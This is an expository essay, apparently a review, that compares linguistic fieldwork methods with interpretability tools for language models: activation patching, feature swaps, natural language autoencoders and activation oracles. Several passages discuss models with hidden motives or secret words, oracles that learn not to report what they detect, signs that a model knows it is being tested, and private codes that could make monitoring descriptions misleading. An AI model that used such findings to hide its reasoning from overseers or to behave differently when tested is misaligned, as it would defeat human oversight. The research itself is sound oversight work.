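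People sometimes gave answers that the designers counted as wrong. Many accepted that a bakery north of Chao is to the south once Chao turns around. This looks like a slip, because compass directions don't depend on which way anyone faces. But researchers who want to find out whether a model's "north" tracks the human concept have to decide whether such answers are slips or part of how people use the word.

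Larger collections test grammar more than meaning. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) contains 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, generated by changing the form of a verb, as in "The boys walk" and "The boys walks". Of the 42 large models tested, the best two chose the correct sentence 90.2% of the time on average. In 14 languages, many of which have little text online, small models trained only on that language did significantly better than all 42.

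At this scale, nobody can check that every pair contains the intended contrast. For example, Turkish speakers can use either a singular or a plural verb in "The boys are walking", and the singular is more common. A model that prefers the singular follows Turkish usage but would be marked wrong. Jumelet and colleagues therefore measured how regularly subjects and verbs agree in annotated texts, and dropped the conditions in which agreement was clearly not required. They also found that models made more mistakes when the correct verb form took more tokens than the wrong one, a difference in length that no human consultant would notice.

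Words like "anymore" bring such tests closer to meaning. In most varieties of English, "She does not drink milk anymore" is fine and "She drinks milk anymore" is not, because "anymore" needs a negation or a word with a similar meaning, such as "hardly". *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) contains over 12,000 such pairs in 33 languages. Twelve multilingual models averaged 98.5% in English and 88.8% in Dutch, where scores ranged from 75.7% to 95.8% (Gemma 3 27B). A program that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 62.3% in English but 89.5% in Finnish. A high score in Finnish is therefore much weaker evidence than a high score in English that a model has learned what the words require.

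Native speakers of 17 of the languages reviewed samples of the pairs and found the intended contrast missing in 9.6% of their judgements, and in 30% of those for English. For example, removing the negation from "She won't eat anything" leaves "She will eat anything", which is also acceptable but has another meaning. The share in the whole collection was probably lower, because the samples deliberately included pairs on which models had strongly preferred the supposedly wrong sentence. Güven and colleagues then corrected or discarded the faulty pairs. Without this review, they would have counted many of them as model errors.

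### A minimal pair inside the network

In the valve story, the researcher states what the engineer believes, but nobody can stipulate what a model believes when it makes its own statements. Whether a model is honest, in the sense of saying what it believes, depends on its internal state, and changing the prompt usually alters many parts of that state at once. An intervention can create a minimal pair of internal states by keeping the prompt the same and changing only one internal component.

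The standard method, activation patching, borrows the replacement state from a second prompt. GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, correctly continues "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Let this be the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt has the same structure with other names. Let Δ be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The researcher then proceeds as follows:

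1. Run the clean prompt, save the activations at every layer and token, and record Δ.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record Δ again. It should be much lower.
3. Run the corrupted prompt once more, but at one layer and one token overwrite the activation with the saved clean one.
4. Let the remaining layers run and record Δ for the patched run.
5. Repeat this for other layers, tokens or smaller components.

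*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a 2026 study of how models count letters, gives the usual measure of success:

share restored = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

If Δ is 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 after the patch, the patch has restored 75% of the preference. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used pairs of this kind to identify a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Patching that head alone restored 102% of the preference. The figure can exceed 100% because other heads lower the preference for the correct answer.

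A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting a clean state into a corrupted run shows what restores the behaviour, while putting a corrupted state into a clean run shows what breaks it. The two tests can give different results if the model has more than one way of reaching its answer.

Munigety's results on features suggest that this happens. Munigety used a sparse autoencoder to find features in GPT-2 small that responded strongly to one name and hardly at all to others. Switching one off lowered the model's preference for its name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.7. With fifteen switched off at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. The most selective features tended to have weaker effects on the answer. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features mostly responded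 to names as before, but their influence on the answer fell considerably. In this case, the model could largely do without such features, even though a feature that responds only to "Mary" seems an ideal candidate for what the model means by "Mary". GPT-2 small is an old and tiny model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

Patching needs controls much like those of a field session. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) lists ten checks for a patching result. They include confirming that the corrupted prompt resembles the model's normal input and changes its behaviour, recording both unpatched runs before patching, and repeating the test with other corruptions and prompts.

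### From Austin to Sacramento

Researchers can also change a model's internal state without using a matching prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". That alone is weak evidence that the model used the feature to answer, because the name Dallas could activate a Texas feature that plays no part in the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

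The result is persuasive because the prediction was specific. Damage to almost any important part of the network might have stopped the model from saying "Austin", but very few changes would have made it name the capital of California instead. The result also counts against the idea that the model had only memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

But the swap alone does not rule out every rival interpretation. It would have had the same effect if the two features stood for "answer Austin" and "answer Sacramento". Asking about the state's largest city would distinguish these interpretations, because swapping features for states should change the answer from Houston to Los Angeles, while swapping features for particular capitals should not.

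Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for checking an interpretation. Their one reservation is that the features belong to a replacement model, which Anthropic's researchers trained to imitate the original while keeping its components readable. The replacement could match the original's outputs and still work differently inside. But the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, and a badly mistaken replacement would tend to predict effects that don't appear. Šekrst and Geld also note that the method takes a lot of human work for each prompt, so nobody can apply it to everything a model says.

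### Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone

Unlike a linguist, who can see that changing a case marker leaves the other words the same, a researcher who changes a direction in activation space cannot see what other information that direction carries. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test for this in *RAVEL*. They run the model on "Tokyo is a large city", save the part of the activation that supposedly holds Tokyo's continent, and put it into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". If the interpretation is right, the model should answer "Asia", but with the same replacement it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

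The share of cases in which the target attribute changes as predicted is the cause score, and the share in which other attributes stay the same is the isolation score. The overall score is their average:

disentanglement = ½ (cause + isolation)

Swapping the whole activation is a useful baseline. It can give Paris Tokyo's continent, but it is likely to transfer Tokyo's language and time zone too. On Llama 2 7B, with five kinds of entity from cities to verbs, swapping the whole activation scored 40.5%, and using features from a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6%. The best method, at 60.1%, was a version of distributed alignment search, which learns its directions from interventions whose correct outcomes the researcher supplies. Huang and colleagues trained this version to leave other attributes unchanged (isolation) as well as to change the intended one (cause). For cities, attributes also became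 easier to separate in later layers, so a failure in an early layer does not show that the model never separates them.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark that compares interpretability methods, includes a version of this test for cities. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives the published scores for two small models from 2024 and adds scores for its own method, which learns from the model's own answers instead of from correct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct outcomes for one of these models, Gemma 2 2B, at each method's best layer.

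| What the researcher exchanges | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 62 | 51 | 55 |
| The whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 |
| Selected neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 |
| Directions from Muratore and Mathis | 80 | 60 | 64 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 85 | 67 | 70 |

Random directions do fairly well, presumably because they change little and half of the test cases require no change. Even the best method is only modestly better than random directions at isolating country and language. Sparse autoencoder features are no better overall than plain neurons, which is disappointing because they were designed to separate concepts.

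Another *MIB* task tests an exact prediction about addition. To add 17 and 25, a person carries a one, but 30 + 47 involves no carrying. If a researcher finds the state that holds the carry and copies it from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. On Llama 3.1 8B, distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer in 65% of cases at the best layer, compared with 26% for random directions. The same method almost always moved the answer in multiple-choice questions. These figures are a better guide to how often such interventions work than the Dallas result, which is a single striking success.

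Entries that used non-linear functions, which are more flexible than linear ones, substantially improved scores on this part of the benchmark, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Muratore and Mathis use only linear directions because success with a non-linear mapping is weaker evidence about what the model does. They add that even when one set of linear directions passes, other sets may pass too.

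One of their experiments concerns a choice that fieldworkers also face, whether to describe the language as the consultant speaks it or as it ought to be. Muratore and Mathis trained one set of directions on the correct answers to science questions and another on the model's own answers, including its mistakes. They then copied states from questions that the model had answered wrongly. The directions trained on the model's own answers carried the wrong answer over in 86% of cases, compared with 72% for those trained on correct answers, so a study of what a model means should include its mistakes.

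### When an edit changes more than its target

An edit with side effects is a minimal pair that differs in two respects. If an exchange changes both the continent and the language that the model gives for Paris, the researcher has found a place where information about Paris is stored, but can't say that the exchanged part stands for the continent. The researcher also can't safely predict how the same edit will affect the answer to an untested question.

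Huang and colleagues compared five supervised methods, and none of them could separate certain pairs of attributes. A city's country and language changed together, and so did its latitude and longitude. The model may store the two attributes in overlapping directions, or it may infer one from the other. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of an ideal edit that moves Paris to Japan and leaves its language French. But somebody who came to believe that Paris was in Japan might reasonably conclude that its people speak Japanese.

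A model edited to place Paris in Japan would do well on isolation if it still placed Paris in Europe, although it would have failed to draw an obvious conclusion from its new belief. A representation that tracks a human concept should support the same inferences as the concept, so researchers should not always want perfect isolation. A better test would check whether the attributes that follow from the edited one change with it and the others stay the same. Latitude does not follow from longitude, so the failure to separate them looks more like overlapping storage than inference.

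The valve example runs into the same difficulty inside a model. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that seems to represent what the model believes about a valve, reverses it, and sees the model's report change. This is evidence that the model reports what it believes only if the edit didn't also change what the model expects the inspector to accept. If it changed both, the new report fits belief and acceptance equally well, and the likelihood ratio is back to 1. To rule this out, the researcher would have to ask the edited model how the inspector will react and check that its answer hasn't changed. Muratore and Mathis caution that their method needs a short, explicit list of the answers a variable can produce, and that abstract variables may not have one. A valve's position does, but listing everything an evaluator might accept is much harder.

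## Translation and back-translation: putting activations into English

A linguist who asks for a translation usually gets a quick and useful answer, but Matthewson advises treating it as "a clue rather than a result". In the passage that Abramovitz and Močnik quote, Matthewson adds that only truth-value judgements in particular contexts are real evidence about truth conditions. Dingemanse (2015), in *Folk definitions in linguistic fieldwork*, describes a fieldworker who took a remark to mean that some people had already arrived. He stopped recording, packed his equipment and rushed to the waterfront, but found nobody there because the remark meant only that they had started to move his way.

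Interpretability researchers now have tools that translate activations into English. Their output reads like a finished answer, and no empty waterfront exposes the mistakes.

### What a translation can hide

Hellwig (2012), in *Lexicalization of property concepts*, glosses *b'áng*, a word in the West Chadic language Goemai of Nigeria, as "become red". To call something "a red one", speakers need a longer form, *gòe-b'áng*. Most Goemai words for properties are likewise inchoative verbs, which express a change into a state, whereas English mostly uses adjectives for the same ideas. An English speaker can call a cloth red without implying that it was ever another colour, so a linguist who translates *b'áng* as "red" loses the change that the verb expresses. An earlier article by Hellwig, *Meaning and translation in linguistic fieldwork* (2010), identifies several points at which the meanings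 of translation equivalents crept into the analysis of such words. Hellwig's *Fieldwork among the Goemai in Nigeria* recommends combining methods, so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another.

Back-translation, a common check on translators, might not catch this error. One person translates a text, a second translates it back without seeing the original, and someone compares the result with the original. Suppose the first translator writes "red" for *b'áng* and the second writes *b'áng* for "red". The back-translation matches the original, even though "red" leaves out part of what *b'áng* means.

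Speakers' judgements of sentences in context can reveal what a translation misses. Abramovitz and Močnik studied the Koryak verb *ivək*, which can often be translated as "think". But speakers accept a sentence in which Hewngyto *ivək* that it is raining and also *ivək* that it is not. They reject the same sentence with a Koryak verb meaning "believe". So *ivək* can express something weaker than thinking, close to "allow for the possibility". Translation can also miss a distinction that the contact language lacks. Abramovitz and Močnik note that a linguist who studied French through Koryak, whose pronouns have no gender, could not learn from a simple translation that *elle* means "she".

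Even careful linguists rely on assumptions about equivalence. Deal's *Reasoning about equivalence in semantic fieldwork* (2014) examines two of them. One is that a sentence and its translation mean the same thing. The other is that, in a given context, speakers of any language will accept and reject sentences that express the same range of propositions. Deal finds both useful but warns against following either blindly, because languages differ in what it is possible and practical to say in them. Dalabon has separate hopping verbs for different kangaroos, so its speakers may have no practical way to say merely that something hops.

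What would make a translation correct, then? Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein gave an early answer for machines in *Translating Neuralese* (2017). They studied small neural networks that had learned to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. No dictionary covers such messages, so Andreas, Dragan and Klein compared their effects. A machine message *m* and an English sentence *e* match if a listener would form the same beliefs about the speaker's situation from either one. The best translation of *m* is the sentence *e* with the smallest average value of

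D( beliefs after *m* , beliefs after *e* )

where the beliefs are probabilities over the situations the speaker might be in, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. By this standard "red" is a poor translation of *b'áng*, because a listener who hears the verb also learns that something changed. But the standard depends on who is listening, and the best-known method for translating activations uses a listener that is not a person.

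### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a method that translates an activation into English and back. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from a target model, the one they want to understand, and train two altered copies of it. The verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. One round trip goes as follows:

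1. The target model reads a text. The researchers save its activation *h* at one token and one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network, and scale it to length one.
2. They insert *h* into the verbaliser's prompt in the place where a word would normally go. The prompt asks for a description, and the verbaliser writes four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and nothing else. A learned adjustment of its final state gives an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation.
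4. The squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² measures how much the round trip lost.

Training lowers the average of this distance, called the loss. To report the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the loss with the error of a system that ignores its input and always guesses the mean activation *h̄*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

If guessing the mean gave an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's average error was 0.15, the fraction would be 0.7, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so a description of a few hundred words preserves most of the variation between activations, but by no means all.

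The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. Neither method requires the description to be true or even readable. Gibberish that the reconstructor could decode would earn the same reward, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score rose.

Two measures keep the descriptions in English. The first is a warm start for both networks before reinforcement learning. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads passages and summarises what a language model would be "thinking about" where each passage stops. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activations from the summaries. The warm start alone brings the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. The second measure is a penalty during reinforcement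 learning that discourages the verbaliser from moving far from the word choices it learned in the warm start.

The verbaliser therefore learned from one model's guesses about another's internal processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also found that the style of the summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, persisted through training, so fluency and good organisation are not evidence that a description is accurate.

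There is good evidence that verbalisers do respond to the activation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted the activations of single words, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Across four open models, 80 to 87% of the verbalisers' descriptions included the word that completes the analogy, here "queen", and hardly any included the subtracted word. The activation for "woman" might have produced "queen" by itself, so they also looked at only those analogies where the added word never produced the answer alone. The rate was still 77 to 82%. The combined activations came from no actual text, so the verbalisers could not have succeeded by recovering a passage. However, the test covered only single common words, which are about the easiest content to name.

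### From rabbit to mouse

Because the reconstructor turns English into activations, researchers can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

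They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gave a direction Δ, which they added to the model's real activation at the line break:

new *h* = *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets how strong the push is. Taking the difference also removes errors that the two reconstructions share. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier work had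 located rhyme planning.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and pushed the activation in the resulting direction. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push. The edit didn't mention any numbers, so the push can't have worked by making a mentioned number more likely.

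This is the better evidence of the two, but small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state influenced the choice, but point out that this state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and that editing any of these would have the same effect.

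### Invented details, and reading for themes

The description of the couplet also contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Such inventions, called confabulations, are common. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such claims against the source texts and found that the rate of false ones stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

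Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the topic. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

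Given these results, Anthropic's researchers read descriptions for their themes and try to confirm a finding by independent methods before they fully trust it, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's plain-language account of the method. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to Russian well before the first Russian word of the answer, and in one conversation before the user had mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

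A fieldworker would recognise this procedure, in which a translation suggested an idea and the training data provided evidence for it. In a harder trial, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and gave it to an automated auditor. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in only 12 to 15% of attempts with the verbaliser's help, but this was still better than the under 3% it achieved with other tools.

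### Putting questions to an activation

An activation oracle is also a language model that reads another model's activations, but it answers specific questions, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know. It needs no reconstructor, and users can ask directly about what they want to know.

The accuracy of oracles varies widely. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four of them on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracles named the word in 17 to 65% of the samples. Asking them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 was not useful, and one oracle reported 100% for both a correct answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer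 appeared was a better guide to whether the answer was correct. Accuracy also rose, and in one case more than doubled, when the oracle had to choose from a list of 20 candidate words. But the oracle will then always name a word on the list, so this method works only if the investigator has already thought of the right answer.

A question can suggest its answer, as it can in fieldwork. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded questions slightly, their oracles' scores changed by up to ten percentage points. They consider an unprompted mention of Russian stronger evidence than a "yes" to a question about whether the user seems Russian. In this respect, the verbaliser has an advantage over the oracle.

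An oracle can also fail to report something that is in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from a model with a secret word can make it worse at naming that word, the opposite of what they expected. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the ordinary version of the model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. A probe could still detect the word inside this last group, so the information had reached them and they had learned not to report it. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model under study lacks it.

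### Changing one claim at a time

A natural language autoencoder comes with a score, and it is tempting to take a high score as a sign that the description is accurate. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on a system that others had released for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions and changed each to a false or different alternative, leaving the rest of the description alone. If the reconstruction depends on a claim, changing it should lower the score. Dingeto calls such a claim grounded:

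drop = score(original description) − score(description with one claim changed)

The score is 0 for a reconstruction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The original descriptions averaged 0.84. A claim counted as grounded if editing it lowered the score by more than 0.05. About 2% of claims met this threshold, compared with 4.2% for a more lenient threshold and 1.6% for a stricter one. Each edit had to change only one thing, as in a minimal pair. The model Dingeto first tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times larger.

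An ungrounded claim may still be true, because the reconstructor may have learned to ignore a fact that the verbaliser stated correctly. The 2% is also a lower bound, because the score reacts weakly even to content that the activation does hold. In one control, Dingeto knew that a topic was present, but a related test detected it only 28% of the time. If the claim-changing test detected grounded claims at that rate, the true share of grounded claims would still be only about 8%.

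The score apparently comes from the gist of the descriptions. Paraphrasing them lowered it only from 0.84 to 0.75, while blanking out the content words reduced it to 0.04. Probes on the same activations recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the general topic. The activation seems to lack many of the details, at least in any form these tools can read, but the verbaliser is trained to write specific descriptions anyway.

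Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar result in a different way, also with a released system for Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper describes training as a game in which a speaker (the verbaliser) sends a message and a listener has to reconstruct what the speaker saw. A person who uses the message to monitor a model plays a different game, in which the listener must choose the true account from several candidates. Training never includes the rival accounts, so it doesn't teach the verbaliser to rule them out.

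For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor matched the activation more closely when given the real description than when given each of eight descriptions of other conversations. It did in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were instead copies of the real description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the real description gave the closer match only about 60% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47 to 73%, which includes chance. On average, changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that left every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

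Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. But verbalisers often confabulate, so some of the original claims were probably false too, and there was no reason to expect the reconstructor to favour those. The 60% therefore reflects both a reconstructor that is barely sensitive to single claims and a verbaliser that gets some of them wrong. Which fault is responsible matters little to someone who wants to rely on a single sentence of a description.

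### Private codes

A verbaliser and a reconstructor trained together could also come to use English words in senses of their own. Dingeto tested this with simple stories built from a fixed template, so that the true content of every activation was known. Each story has a name, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. Dingeto trained small models on the stories, saved an activation from the middle of each one, and trained a verbaliser and reconstructor on these activations in the standard way.

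In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The verbaliser wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, and that she later painted and found a shell. The reconstruction still scored 0.94.

| Claim in the description | True of the story? | Drop in score when the claim is changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | yes | 0.01 |
| at the market | no | 0.10 |
| carrying a mirror | no | 0.11 |
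| goes on to paint | no | 0.14 |
| finds a shell | no | 0.00 |

"Market", "mirror" and "paint" are false, but the reconstruction depends on them. Dingeto calls such words private codes. The two networks had developed a convention in which "market" helped to identify this activation, regardless of the word's ordinary meaning. "Paint" is the oddest case because the activity comes after the point where Dingeto saved the activation, so the activation could not have contained it. Codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training.

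Dingeto exposed them with a second reconstructor that had never seen the first pair's output. With the original reconstructor, 53 to 89% of the claims in the coded positions were grounded. With the independent one, only 8 to 23% were, while true claims stayed grounded. If the new reconstructor had just been worse, fewer of the true claims would have stayed grounded too. Back-translation has the same weakness when the two translators always work together. They may agree that "market" stands for a forest, and only a third translator will notice.

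The released systems show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions without changing their meaning. The median loss was 2.1% of the loss from substituting a description of a different conversation, although about one rewording in twenty lost more than 25%, for no visible reason. Putting the words in random order produced a loss of 15%, so any private convention there probably concerns word order more than word meaning. The systems tested so far mostly use English in the ordinary way, but rewarding reconstruction doesn't guarantee that future systems will.

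Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model alongside small linear classifiers that must read chosen facts from its activations, which keeps those facts easy to find. In the synthetic stories, the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text, 44% of the words that a new verbaliser reported were in the passage, compared with 6% without the remedy. But developers must choose the facts in advance, and the benefit faded within a few hundred training steps after the classifiers were removed. The remedy also shows only that a model stores a fact, not that the model uses it.

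### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even a description without codes or invented details can mislead. Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an activation and explaining what it does. In their example, a description first links a state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then interprets it as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first half to find the right activation. The second half, which is what a reader wants to know, could therefore be false without lowering the score.

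Šekrst and Geld make the same point with the experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. They assume for the sake of argument that a reconstructor recovers the same activation from either phrase. Both phrases would then get the same score, but only "the state where Dallas is" indicates how the model got from the question to "Austin". Replacing Texas with California tested the role Texas played in that process. A reconstruction score only compares two activations, so it doesn't test a prediction about behaviour.

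Changing "reward" to "penalty" moved the reconstruction enough to alter the model's answers, so one might object that words about purpose do affect it. Šekrst and Geld reply that the score measures only how far a word moves the reconstruction, and that a false word that moves it equally little would therefore score just as well.

In Dingeto's audit, most specific claims hardly affected the reconstruction, which supports this reply. The argument applies to the score but not to the steering experiments, because those tested what the model would do.

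Šekrst and Geld therefore want descriptions to keep the two kinds of claim in separate fields, and to mark any claim about a state's role as a hypothesis until it passes a test by intervention. They also want developers to publish how often a verbaliser confabulates on checkable claims, and to demand stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. The reconstructor helps with testing claims about role, because a researcher can edit the clause that makes the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score gives the clause no support. If it does, the researcher can steer the model in the direction of that change and check whether it behaves as the clause predicts.

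The hardest cases are those where nobody can check the answer independently, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers found signs of this belief in the verbaliser's descriptions for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and for under 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude. The signs mostly became rarer when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. They also became more common when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and less common when they pushed them away from it.

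Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they doubt that these results show it is a belief. The state might instead track whether a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. One detail in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results supports this doubt. Their method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in both the user was designing evaluations. The descriptions had picked up testing as a topic, although nobody was testing the model.

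## Semantic typology: the same stimuli shown to many languages, and to models

A translation cannot show whether Goemai *b'áng* and English "red" cover the same things. Semantic typology compares how languages divide a domain, such as colour or spatial relations, into words. Researchers usually show speakers of each language the same colour chips, drawings or films, ask what each one is called, and compare which items share a name.

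### From names to numbers

The linguist chooses a domain, builds a set of stimuli that varies along the dimensions likely to matter, and asks speakers of each language to name every item. *The semantic categories of cutting and breaking events* (Majid, Bowerman and colleagues, 2007) compares this to a psychologist's card-sorting task, in which people put similar pictures into one pile. Describing two film clips with the same verb is like putting them in one pile, and the linguist can see which clips are grouped together without knowing how to translate the verb.

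Languages differ in how many words they have for a domain, so typologists convert the piles into distances between stimuli. Levinson and Meira (2003), in *'Natural concepts' in the spatial topological domain*, studied adpositions, the class that includes prepositions such as "in" and "on". Their measure for any two pictures in one language is

dissimilarity = (all adpositions − adpositions that cover both pictures) / all adpositions

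Speakers of Tiriyó, a language of Brazil and Suriname, used 16 adpositions for the whole set of pictures, and two of them covered both picture 2 and picture 54. The dissimilarity between these two pictures in Tiriyó is (16 − 2)/16, or about 0.87. Levinson and Meira added up the values for nine languages, which gave this pair 8.15 out of 9. A computer program then drew a map on which pictures that often share a word lie close together.

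As a side effect, the formula places pictures that share a word closer together when the language has fewer adpositions. Two pictures that share one word get 0.94 in a language with 16 adpositions but 0.75 in a language with four. Majid and colleagues used a cruder score, counting two clips as the same in a language if at least one speaker described both with the same verb, and as different otherwise. This score doesn't depend directly on the number of verbs, but a single odd answer can make two clips count as the same.

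Naming also shows which word a speaker prefers, though other words may be equally true. Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, has the adpositions *p:uu*, "attached to", and *'nedê*, "attached by spiking". Asked about clothes pinned to a line, two of four consultants first said *p:uu* and two said *'nedê*. The two who said *'nedê* would also accept *p:uu*, but the other two would not switch to *'nedê*. Levinson and Meira concluded that *'nedê* is the more specific word, as "inside" is more specific than "in". From the first answers alone, the consultants would have seemed to disagree about what the words mean.

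### Colours, places and broken things

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that all languages draw their basic colour words from the same 11 categories. They had data from 20 languages, 17 of them written languages of industrialised societies. They tested only one speaker of most of these languages, in the San Francisco Bay area, and every speaker also knew English. The World Color Survey was a response to these weaknesses. Its fieldworkers visited speakers of 110 unwritten languages, about 24 for each language, and asked them to name the colours of 330 chips. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from black to white.

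Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, tested whether the words in these languages cluster more than chance would produce, since people easily see clusters in random dots. They placed each word at the average position of its chips in a colour space where distance reflects how different two colours look. They then added up the distances from each word to the nearest word in every other language. For comparison, they made 1,000 artificial versions of the survey by rotating each language's words around the hue circle by a random amount, which keeps the relations among a language's own words but destroys any agreement with other languages. The real total was smaller than all 1,000 artificial totals.

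The words also tended to centre on the colours that English names. The 11 chips that best match the basic English colour words each had about 153 word centres from individual speakers, compared with 61 for the other chips. But two words with nearby centres can still have different ranges. Most languages in the survey have one word for both green and blue, and almost all of them include pink with red. A linguist who knew only the centre of a word for red and pink might translate it as "red" and miss the rest of its range.

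Agreement was much weaker for spatial words. Levinson and Meira tested the common assumption that notions such as "in", "on" and "under" are universal and that prepositions simply express them. Fieldworkers showed consultants a booklet of 71 line drawings, each with one object coloured yellow, and asked questions such as "Where is the cup?" The nine languages were unrelated, and the number of consultants for each ranged from 26 for Basque to one for Lavukaleve, spoken in the Solomon Islands.

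Levinson and Meira mapped the words of four languages onto the same arrangement of drawings. No two drawings in the "in" and "on" areas fell into the same group in all four languages. The only three drawings that did showed one thing under another. Tiriyó has one word for being in water, *hkao*, and another for hanging astride something, *awëe*. Its word *pë(kë)* means roughly "attached to", and speakers accept it for chewing gum stuck to a table. English speakers would describe the gum with "on", the same word they would use for a cup on a table.

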